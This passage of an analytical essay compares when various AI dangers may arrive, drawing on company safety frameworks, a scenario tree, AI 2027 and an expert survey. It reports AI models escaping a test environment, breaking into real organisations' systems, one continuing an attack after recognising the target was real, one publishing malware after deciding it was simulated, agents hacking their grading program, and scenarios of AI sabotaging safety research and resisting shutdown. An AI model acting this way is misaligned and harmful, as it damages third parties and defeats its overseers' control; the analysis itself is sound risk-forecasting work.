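The companies' safety documents help check this order because they record when each company decided that a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (which is close to automated AI R&D). Each has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one.

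| Threshold at OpenAI | First released model treated as reaching it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent, followed by GPT-5 | July 2025 |
| High in cybersecurity (general-purpose models) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 |
| Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
| High in AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 |

The cybersecurity date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which adds that the safeguards were based on those for GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier coding model. In July 2026 OpenAI still rated its newest models below High for self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the first released model to reach High in that category.

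Biology comes before cybersecurity in this table, the reverse of Amodei's order. But OpenAI applied the biological safeguards as a precaution, and with GPT-5 it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. "High" is also defined separately for each area, so a model rated High in biology and one rated High in cybersecurity may not be equally dangerous. Cybersecurity reached the Critical level first, with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated only High in biology. thezvi doubts that it deserved a higher biological rating but isn't sure.

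A precaution may still turn out to be justified. In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work with Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements. The following month, OpenAI confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* for the released model, writing that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

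In that case the precaution came about a month before the finding, but we have no reason to expect the same gap for biology. Release dates can also lag behind the arrival of a capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at High for self-improvement that OpenAI deployed externally, but people inside a company can use a model long before its customers do.

Anthropic's record also begins with biology. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, before it had established that the model needed them. In March it had added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model might pass a threshold for helping novices without being much use to a government laboratory, so when AI becomes dangerous in biology depends on the attacker.

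Evidence on automated AI R&D has become harder to interpret as the models have improved. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk very low, on the grounds that its models couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The models had become too good for most of the company's autonomy tests to measure.

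By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. According to an article on Webull, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still judged that its models were below its threshold, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so OpenAI's higher rating in November doesn't show that it was ahead.

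Neither company has a comparable threshold for mass unemployment or a seizure of power. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework (2023), but persuasion is not one of the three categories it tracks now. The table would therefore not show whether AI tools were already changing how people form opinions. These records can help put cyber, biological and research capabilities in order, but a danger's absence from them is not evidence that it will come late.

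### The break-ins of July 2026

For loss of control, there is also some evidence from how models have behaved. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model still in internal testing, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Meta reported a similar case in early August.

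Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

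The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued anyway. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour.
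- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In Anthropic's cases, people created the opportunity by leaving the connection open and running the models without the usual safeguards against misuse. The models needed only fairly basic techniques. It is harder to say whether their behaviour was misaligned. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair to the extent that the company had told the models to attack something and misinformed them about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake.

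The OpenAI case is more worrying because the models created the opportunity themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI, too, had turned safeguards off for the test.

None of this gives a usable probability. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the relevant rate is how often a model breaks in when it has a working connection and a real target within reach, and that could be far higher. When Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, they took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates it called concerning. In every case the models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real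 systems.

The incidents are more informative about delay. The earliest occurred in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume defenders will respond within days, since here they went up to three months without knowing there was anything to respond to.

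Break-ins that end when someone stops the test would not amount to a loss of control, however many there were. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and no model tried to prevent it. The incidents show that unwanted behaviour and opportunity can already occur together, but not whether a system able to resist being shut down would behave in the same way.

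### The warning about agent swarms

Amodei argued in September 2026 that greater capability was the main thing missing, and that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave a timeframe for the capability and a rough severity, but no probability that the takeover would happen. The forecast can't be scored yet because the period runs from March to September 2027.

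The warning also complicates the order Amodei gave in June, which put biological risks before AI autonomy. A swarm that hijacks computers on its own initiative is both a cyberattack and a failure of control, so AI autonomy could become dangerous through hacking before the biological risks arrive.

Security specialists disagreed about the warning. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. Both could be right, since swarms could do that much damage without taking over the whole internet.

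Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised a more useful objection by naming another prerequisite. A swarm of AI agents needs models and a great deal of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked other people's devices. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can notice and cut it off, and if it uses a freely downloadable one, someone has to pay for the computing. Lee concluded that defenders have a "leash" on such a swarm that they never had on a botnet.

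This is a good reason to expect a criminal swarm later than we would from the best model's skills alone. It applies less to agents acting on their own initiative inside an AI company, where the July incident began, because the models and computing power are already available there. The date in Amodei's warning therefore depends partly on how well the companies secure their own systems. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of such plots if they don't have to show the steps. Amodei did name the step from present to greater capability, but he didn't explain how a swarm would keep control of so many different networks while people tried to remove it.

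### Measured effects on jobs

Economists can look for harm to jobs directly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared occupations by their exposure to AI and tracked employment in different age groups after generative AI came into wide use in late 2022.

Employment fell by 13% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks instead of helping people do them, and they affected the number of jobs much more than pay.

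The pattern held when the economists compared workers within the same firm, which allows for the possibility that firms with many exposed workers had a bad few years. It also held when they left out technology companies. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but the study was not an experiment, and something else may have reduced the demand for young people in these occupations.

The 13% also doesn't measure unemployment, because some of the young people who would have taken these jobs will have found others. The group is also a small part of the workforce. The study puts the first detectable effects on employment before the middle of 2025, earlier than OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold or the July break-ins. But this compares a small change in employment with warning signs of other dangers, so it doesn't establish which danger will arrive first. To estimate when mass job loss would arrive, a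 forecaster would need to know how quickly the decline is spreading to older workers and other occupations, and how many of the people affected can't find other work.

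## Comparing risks through scenarios

Forecasters can roughly date each danger by working out what it requires, but this method treats the dangers one at a time. Scenarios help them think about combinations. For example, an AI system that escapes control would be a different problem in a country with mass unemployment and a government that no longer answers to voters than in a country much like those of today.

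Some forecasters draw a tree in which each fork is a question about the future and each branch is a possible answer with a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that combination of answers. Others write a story about a single path and check whether each event could plausibly follow from the one before. A story can't rank dangers by likelihood as a tree can, but writing one may reveal that a forecast or plan is missing a step.

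### A tree of AGI catastrophes

One entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest about AGI uses a tree to compare loss of control with other AGI-related catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear winter. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 26%, based on forecasts from the website Metaculus and a model of when AGI will arrive. The tree then divides up that 26%.

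It has four forks:

- **Competition:** whether companies or states spend more than a year trying to win at all costs.
- **Takeoff speed:** how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it.
- **Leading actors:** whether one AI system dominates or several exist side by side.
- **Alignment:** whether the AI is misaligned.

The entrants gave intense competition a 60% chance. They gave a fast takeoff a 50% chance if competition is intense and 30% if it is mild. The table shows how those branches combine and the probabilities the entrants assigned to the last two forks.

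| Competition and takeoff | Share of catastrophes | Chance of a single leading AI | Chance of misalignment with one leading AI | Chance of misalignment with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, fast | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Intense, slow | 30% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Mild, fast | 12% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Mild, slow | 28% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

For example, the path with intense competition, a fast takeoff, a single leading AI and misalignment has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 12.6%. The eight paths that end in misaligned AI add up to 64%.

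At the end of each path, the entrants judged how often the catastrophe would be a loss of control and how often humanity could recover from it. After multiplying by the 26%, they arrived at these probabilities, given AGI by 2070 (the rounded figures don't add up exactly):

| | Loss of control | Other catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
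| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Loss of control is less likely here than the other catastrophes, but more severe. About 63% of losses of control are unrecoverable, compared with 35% of the other catastrophes. The entry mislabels its 5.7% as the probability of an existential catastrophe given loss of control, which is about 63% in this tree. The 5.7% is the probability that people both lose control and never recover.

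Changing the inputs shows which of them matter. If the 26% should be 13%, every figure in the second table halves, but the order stays the same. Competition matters surprisingly little. Someone certain that it will be intense would raise the misaligned share from 64% to 69%, and someone certain that it will be mild would lower it to 57%.

The judgements at the ends of the paths matter far more. If loss of control made up 37% of the catastrophes instead of 35%, with the same recovery rates, it would overtake the others in the unrecoverable row. Nobody can estimate that share to within two percentage points, so the tree gives no good reason to rank either kind above the other. The entrants' more modest conclusion, that catastrophes other than loss of control deserve more attention, is better supported.

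The tree is also easy to misuse because every branch is conditional on a catastrophe happening. Suppose a forecaster thinks that intense competition has a 50% chance and doubles the risk of catastrophe. Competition will then have been intense in 67% of catastrophes, so the first fork should be 67%, not 50%. For the same reason, the tree can't show what a treaty to reduce competition would achieve. The treaty would be meant to lower the 26%, but lowering the first branch only divides the same 26% differently.

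### Three trajectories

Forethought outlines three orders in which the changes could come, without giving any of them a probability.

| Trajectory | What happens first | The world when AGI arrives | What becomes urgent now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with the same institutions | Preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps to slow AI down in a coordinated way |
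| Turbocharged economy | AI agents drive growth in many industries, research speeds up but still needs people, and many workers lose their jobs | AI is a major political issue, governments struggle to keep up, and different groups may hold power | Legal and technical rules for agents of roughly human ability; keeping power balanced and liberal governments legitimate |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | People with the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today | Measuring which tools deserve trust; planning for large-scale coordination |

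On the silent path, it makes sense to leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help. That would be a bad idea on the turbocharged path, which could go well or badly depending on what people do early. People might learn by trial and error how to handle capable agents, and a richer society might spend more on safety. But the same growth could create a large unemployed class, let small elites make the key decisions in private, and produce technologies that set off wars.

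The trajectory matters even for plans that involve little technology. Spending years winning the trust of today's senior officials, in order to advise them later, is probably worthwhile if AI follows the silent path. But if the economy takes off first, voters angry about lost jobs may have voted those officials out before the advice is needed.

Forethought worries that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture AGI arriving in today's world than in one that has already changed radically. This is separate from the dispute over whether that path is likely. The three paths can also overlap, since an economy could boom while AI changes how people get their information, so a forecaster shouldn't give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

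### *AI 2027* as a story

*AI 2027* follows one path in great detail. The path is fairly close to the silent one, and loss of control comes early. By late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil and 10,000 people have protested in Washington, but most of the economy is still recognisable. Co-author Eli Lifland recounts what happens next in the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026). In early 2027 China steals the leading American company's model, which makes the race much closer. AI automates more and more of the company's research during the year. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

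In the ending that AI 2027 presents as more likely, the committee votes to keep racing, and the AI builds a successor that shares its goals. People have effectively lost control by the time robots that build more robots begin to transform industry in 2028. In 2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Loss of control therefore leads to both the economic upheaval and the biological attack in this scenario, though a ranking might treat the three as competing risks.

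In the second ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, power then ends up with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, but its authors didn't expect all of it to happen. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to pick the most likely answer to the main questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalls a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the AI's exact goals.

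A story can't be more probable than its least probable detail, so that choice alone limits the exact story's probability to about 20%. Loss of control could still be more probable than that, because an AI with some other unwanted goal could have taken over in much the same way.

Choosing the most likely event at every point wouldn't have produced a realistic future either. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option would never include it, yet there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. Lifland thinks the scenario probably has too few surprises of this kind.

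The story is also more severe than Lifland expects. Lifland puts the chance that AI systems would kill everyone after taking over at below 50%, because keeping people alive would take few of their resources. Many of the other authors put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the story.

We can learn more from a scenario by changing an assumption and rewriting it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) changes two assumptions in *AI 2027*. The leading company has two rivals only a month behind it, and the misaligned AI resists shutdown. Because both changes are made at once, it is hard to tell which one caused any difference in the outcome.

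### Disasters with no single cause

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers several broad kinds of bad outcome in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026. People might use AI for catastrophic attacks, AI systems might disempower people, a few people might take power, or the world might shift towards authoritarian states. There might also be a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and nobody can point to one event or cause. Barak guesses that if things go badly, the result will be a hot mess. He gives no probability, and he thinks things will more likely than not go well.

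His example begins with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so the best AI is available only to the companies that build it and to the security services. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

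Every step is fairly believable, and none requires a superintelligent AI with plans of its own. But Barak defines the hot mess as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above", so it is partly a category for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. A category that broad could easily be the most probable one, but people couldn't work out from that what to prepare for.

Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that story, an AI called Sable escapes and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power to find a cure. *AI 2027* depends less on a sudden jump in ability, but Barak still thinks recent evidence has made its scenario less likely. Current models misunderstand instructions or take forbidden shortcuts, but they mostly don't pretend to do a task while pursuing an unrelated goal. As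 long as that holds, one model can monitor another without the two colluding.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed eight days after the essay appeared, only partly supports this. The agents tried to hack their grading program, which fits Barak's description of models that pursue an assigned result by unacceptable means. But they also cooperated, which makes it harder to assume that monitors would never collude with the models they watch.

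Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote a similar account, *Catastrophe through Chaos*, in early 2025. It describes his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole. He lists five possible disasters: a war between states, misuse by a single actor, a company that becomes too powerful, a country that does, and rogue AI. All five become serious possibilities at about the same time because they depend on the same jump in what AI can do.

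The scenario depends on AI being reliable enough to give its owners a large strategic advantage while nobody knows how to align superintelligence. The step from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, so people keep some influence but are under great pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another, so none of them feels able to stop.

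Hobbhahn concludes that it is really hard to predict which of the five disasters would come first, and simple arithmetic supports him. If all five have equal hazards, each has a 20% chance of being first. If one has twice the hazard of each of the others, its chance rises to only 33%, so another would probably come first.

Both essays compare the situation to the First World War, but they describe different failures. In Barak's, several problems that would each be survivable add up to a disaster, whereas at least one of the five problems in Hobbhahn's is catastrophic by itself, and the confusion explains why nobody prevented it. Reducing moderate harms such as unemployment and lost trust would therefore do more good in Barak's version. Hobbhahn recommends "triage mode", which means giving up the goal of very low risk and preferring work that could make a difference within a year.

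### When remedies conflict

A measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting the best models to trusted users makes attacks harder but a seizure of power easier. Barak sees this mainly as a conflict between control and distribution. Spreading strong AI widely would help legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens keep watch on the powerful, but it could also help attackers.

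The right balance between helping defenders and blocking attackers depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because AI agents could install updates and watch networks for hospitals and city halls that can't afford full-time security staff. He would therefore put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers.

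He is less sure who gains the advantage in biology. Refusing dangerous requests only delays misuse, because downloadable models keep improving. He would use the delay to build up virus detection, vaccines, protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Barak writes in a personal capacity, but OpenAI makes money from wide access to its models, so readers may want to discount his preference for distribution a little. His hot-mess example still shows how the conflict could matter. In it, the government restricts new models to prevent another attack, and the resulting secrecy helps start an arms race.

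Some measures avoid the problem. Better ways of making AI trustworthy would reduce the risk of loss of control and make it safer to use AI to oversee governments. Checks on DNA orders would make biological attacks harder without giving anyone much power.

### Starting from the failure

A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone badly wrong and works backwards to the causes. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center applied the method to AI-enabled terrorism. Co-author Stephen Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, speed up an informed discussion so that it doesn't happen again.

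The assumed failure is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. Working backwards from this incident, we can infer that the attackers probably used biological, chemical or cyber methods. Their AI model was probably either a commercial one with poor safeguards or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and alter.

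Open-weight models are the harder problem. Casper says that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that a search on Hugging Face turns up 15,000 models that people have already altered to stop them refusing requests. Open models are usually about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

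Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and thinks something will happen eventually. This estimates timing but gives no probability for any given year, and a pre-mortem can't supply one because it assumes the failure happens. The threshold is also low, so we can infer little about the order of the larger dangers from the likely early arrival of such an attack.

Working backwards from a single failure can also hide the downsides of preventing it. Restricting open-weight models looks like an obvious step in a pre-mortem on terrorism, but a pre-mortem on a seizure of power might show that the restrictions had helped the plotters.

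### Details, overlaps and omissions

The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledges several weaknesses of the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. People tend to rate an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and a detailed scenario makes an event easy to imagine. But each added detail can only lower the scenario's probability, like each extra step in Carlsmith's chain. A story also gives readers few clues about which parts its authors are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

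The families of outcome overlap, too. In Barak's example, job losses, terrorism and rivalry between states all contribute to the same war, so the war could count towards several dangers or none. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office (GO-Science), presents five scenarios for testing British policies and says that they are not mutually exclusive. GO-Science built them from six major uncertainties. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, and five scenarios can cover only a few of them.

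A list of dangers also leaves out the ones nobody thought of. A commenter on the contest entry with the scenario tree pointed out that it ignored AI-assisted cyberattacks, and one of the entrants replied that they hadn't really thought about them. By 2026, cyberattacks were among the most imminent large dangers.

Governments make similar mistakes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed what it prepared to do. The paper also notes that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet British preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading a virus, which happened with Covid-19.

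They propose choosing scenarios systematically. They take four classes of danger (loss of control, power concentration, and biological and cyber threats involving AI) and define three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended. In each class, they then look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. In a pilot, the government capabilities that scenarios required varied about as much within a class as between classes. If that is right, ranking the four classes leaves out much of what a planner needs to know. The result is tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

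Mengesha and colleagues look for capabilities that help in many scenarios instead of ranking the scenarios by likelihood. But counting scenarios gives each the same weight, so a capability that helps in six very unlikely scenarios ranks above one that helps in a single likely scenario. They also preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination, which skews the collection towards the worst cases. Declaring the questions in advance makes such choices easier to see but doesn't remove them.

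The best argument for writing scenarios is that they reveal dependencies between events. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before AI could outdo the best human programmers. The writers noticed that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their own policy priorities.

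Work on the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* led to a similar conclusion. Lifland and his coauthors tried to write a version in which the world had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but he says they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it needed unlikely cooperation between countries. This is weaker evidence than the gap in verification technology, which anyone can check, because they may simply have failed to think of a plausible agreement.

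Separate survey questions about the chance of an agreement and the chance of loss of control would probably not reveal either connection. Researchers could test both by asking experts how likely a pause would be to hold with and without good verification technology.

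## What expert surveys say about relative likelihood

A survey can draw on hundreds of specialists, while a scenario reflects the judgement of a few writers. If the specialists all answer the same question about every danger, we can compare their answers. The main attempt at this so far is a study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026.

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries who research AI risks or deal with them professionally. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Repeating the questions helps remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently or hadn't heard an argument. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

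The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each answer is therefore an estimate of how likely a level of harm is by September 2030 in one scenario, and doesn't indicate when in the five years the harm would come.

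### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level reached by any kind. A financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count the same as a pandemic that killed two million people, and neither would have to be permanent.

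The thresholds aren't equally severe. Someone who thinks it's worth spending $10 million to prevent one death should regard a million deaths as equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that permanent authoritarian rule across the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

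A 20% chance of catastrophe in this study doesn't mean a 20% chance of a million deaths. The experts may have had different harms in mind for different risks, such as financial losses from cyberattacks and political harm from power centralisation. If so, two risks with the same percentage could differ greatly in severity.

### How the risks compare

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows six of the most serious risks, with the average estimates of the experts who rated each.

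| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

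"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The 17% for misalignment is inferred from Saeri and colleagues, who report that mitigations lower the figure by 8 points to 9%. The 17% could be off by about a point because of rounding.

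The intervals show how much each average might have changed if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar experts. They don't show how much the experts disagreed, or how wrong they might all be. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and an average can hide that. If three-quarters of a panel say 5% and the rest say 70%, the average is about 21%, which isn't close to anyone's estimate.

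Two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, but the averages are 8.7 points apart, with an interval of roughly 2 to 15 for the gap if we treat the two groups of experts as independent samples. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that experts of this kind think dangerous capabilities are more likely to cause a catastrophe. The gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is half a point, with an interval of about −7 to 8, so either could be higher. Even competitive dynamics, nearly five points lower, might rank above dangerous capabilities with a different sample, so the order of the table's first five rows isn't reliable.

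Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks with the highest average severity in a study, which aren't the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. The list includes false information because of its average severity, but leaves out misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%), which are both more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe.

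MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that average severity is the sum of the harm levels, numbered from 1 to 5, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, one risk has a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 30% of severe, 30% of substantial and 20% of minor. Another has chances of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Both have an average severity of 3.5, although the first is twice as likely to be catastrophic, because the numbering makes the step from severe to catastrophic the same size as the step from minor to substantial. For someone mainly worried about the worst outcomes, the probabilities of catastrophe are therefore more useful than the averages. The averages also barely separate the top five risks, ranging only from 3.44 to 3.49.

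### Misalignment and loss of control

The 17% estimate covers catastrophes by 2030 involving AI systems that act against human goals or values. This category is broader than losing control of AI, and it includes milder outcomes, such as a very expensive accident from which everyone recovers.

The experts' comments show that some of them interpreted it broadly. One gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to complete a task, and then imagined the same thing happening to a national database of airline passengers. Another expected many narrow AI systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause a lot of moderate damage, and so gave less weight to the extremes. A third doubted that AI tools could form goals of their own yet. None of these views is unreasonable, but the experts were giving percentages for rather different things.

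Loss of control also falls partly under the dangerous capabilities category, which includes mass harm caused by misaligned systems. The study therefore has no single figure for loss of control, and adding the 17% and 21.5% figures would count some disasters twice.

Power centralisation has a similar problem. The category covers both the concentration of power in a few hands and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating because of growing inequality without expecting anyone to seize power. Weapons and cyberattacks are also grouped in a single category, so the study can't show whether a cyberattack or a biological attack is more likely.

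### One disaster in several categories

Some of the categories cause others. If a company in a close race skips its safety tests and releases a model that helps terrorists make a virus, that one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

Several experts rated a risk highly because it leads to other harms. One raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after reading other people's comments, because severe harms so often trace back to companies cutting corners. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. This makes it hard to rank competitive dynamics against cyberattacks by likelihood, since the first can lead to the second and the same catastrophe could count under both.

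We also can't work out from these percentages how likely it is that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same disasters accounted for all the risks, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this probability and warn readers not to infer a high one. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, repeats the warning.

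The experts also had to decide how much of a disaster to attribute to AI. One noted that environmental risk was already severe without it. A reader of the study asked whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered all sources of risk. If not, AI may not have made these disasters more likely, and people may simply associate it with everything because it is becoming part of everything. The study can't answer this question. To find out, researchers could ask for the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack if AI stays at its present level, and the chance if it improves as expected.

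### What mitigation changes

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce every risk, but by different amounts. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks at 12% each, and power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" at 11% each. No risk fell below 5%.

Competitive dynamics fell the most in proportion, from 16.6% to 7%, which put it below environmental harm and unemployment. A possible reason, based on one expert's comment, is that AI companies would all suffer from the public reaction to a serious accident, so they have an incentive to cooperate a little. They could, for instance, set up a jointly owned insurance company to enforce minimum safety standards. The expert was less sure about races between countries.

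Saeri and colleagues suggest that the risks with larger reductions may be easier to reduce, may already be the focus of work, or may have started at a higher level. Starting level can't explain everything, since power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by 7 points instead of nearly 10. Experts may see power centralisation as harder to reduce because, as one wrote, the organisations building AI are often those best placed to benefit from it.

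These reductions are only a rough guide to where effort would do the most good. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another an international treaty. They also didn't ask what the measures would cost or which would work.

### Experts rating their own fields

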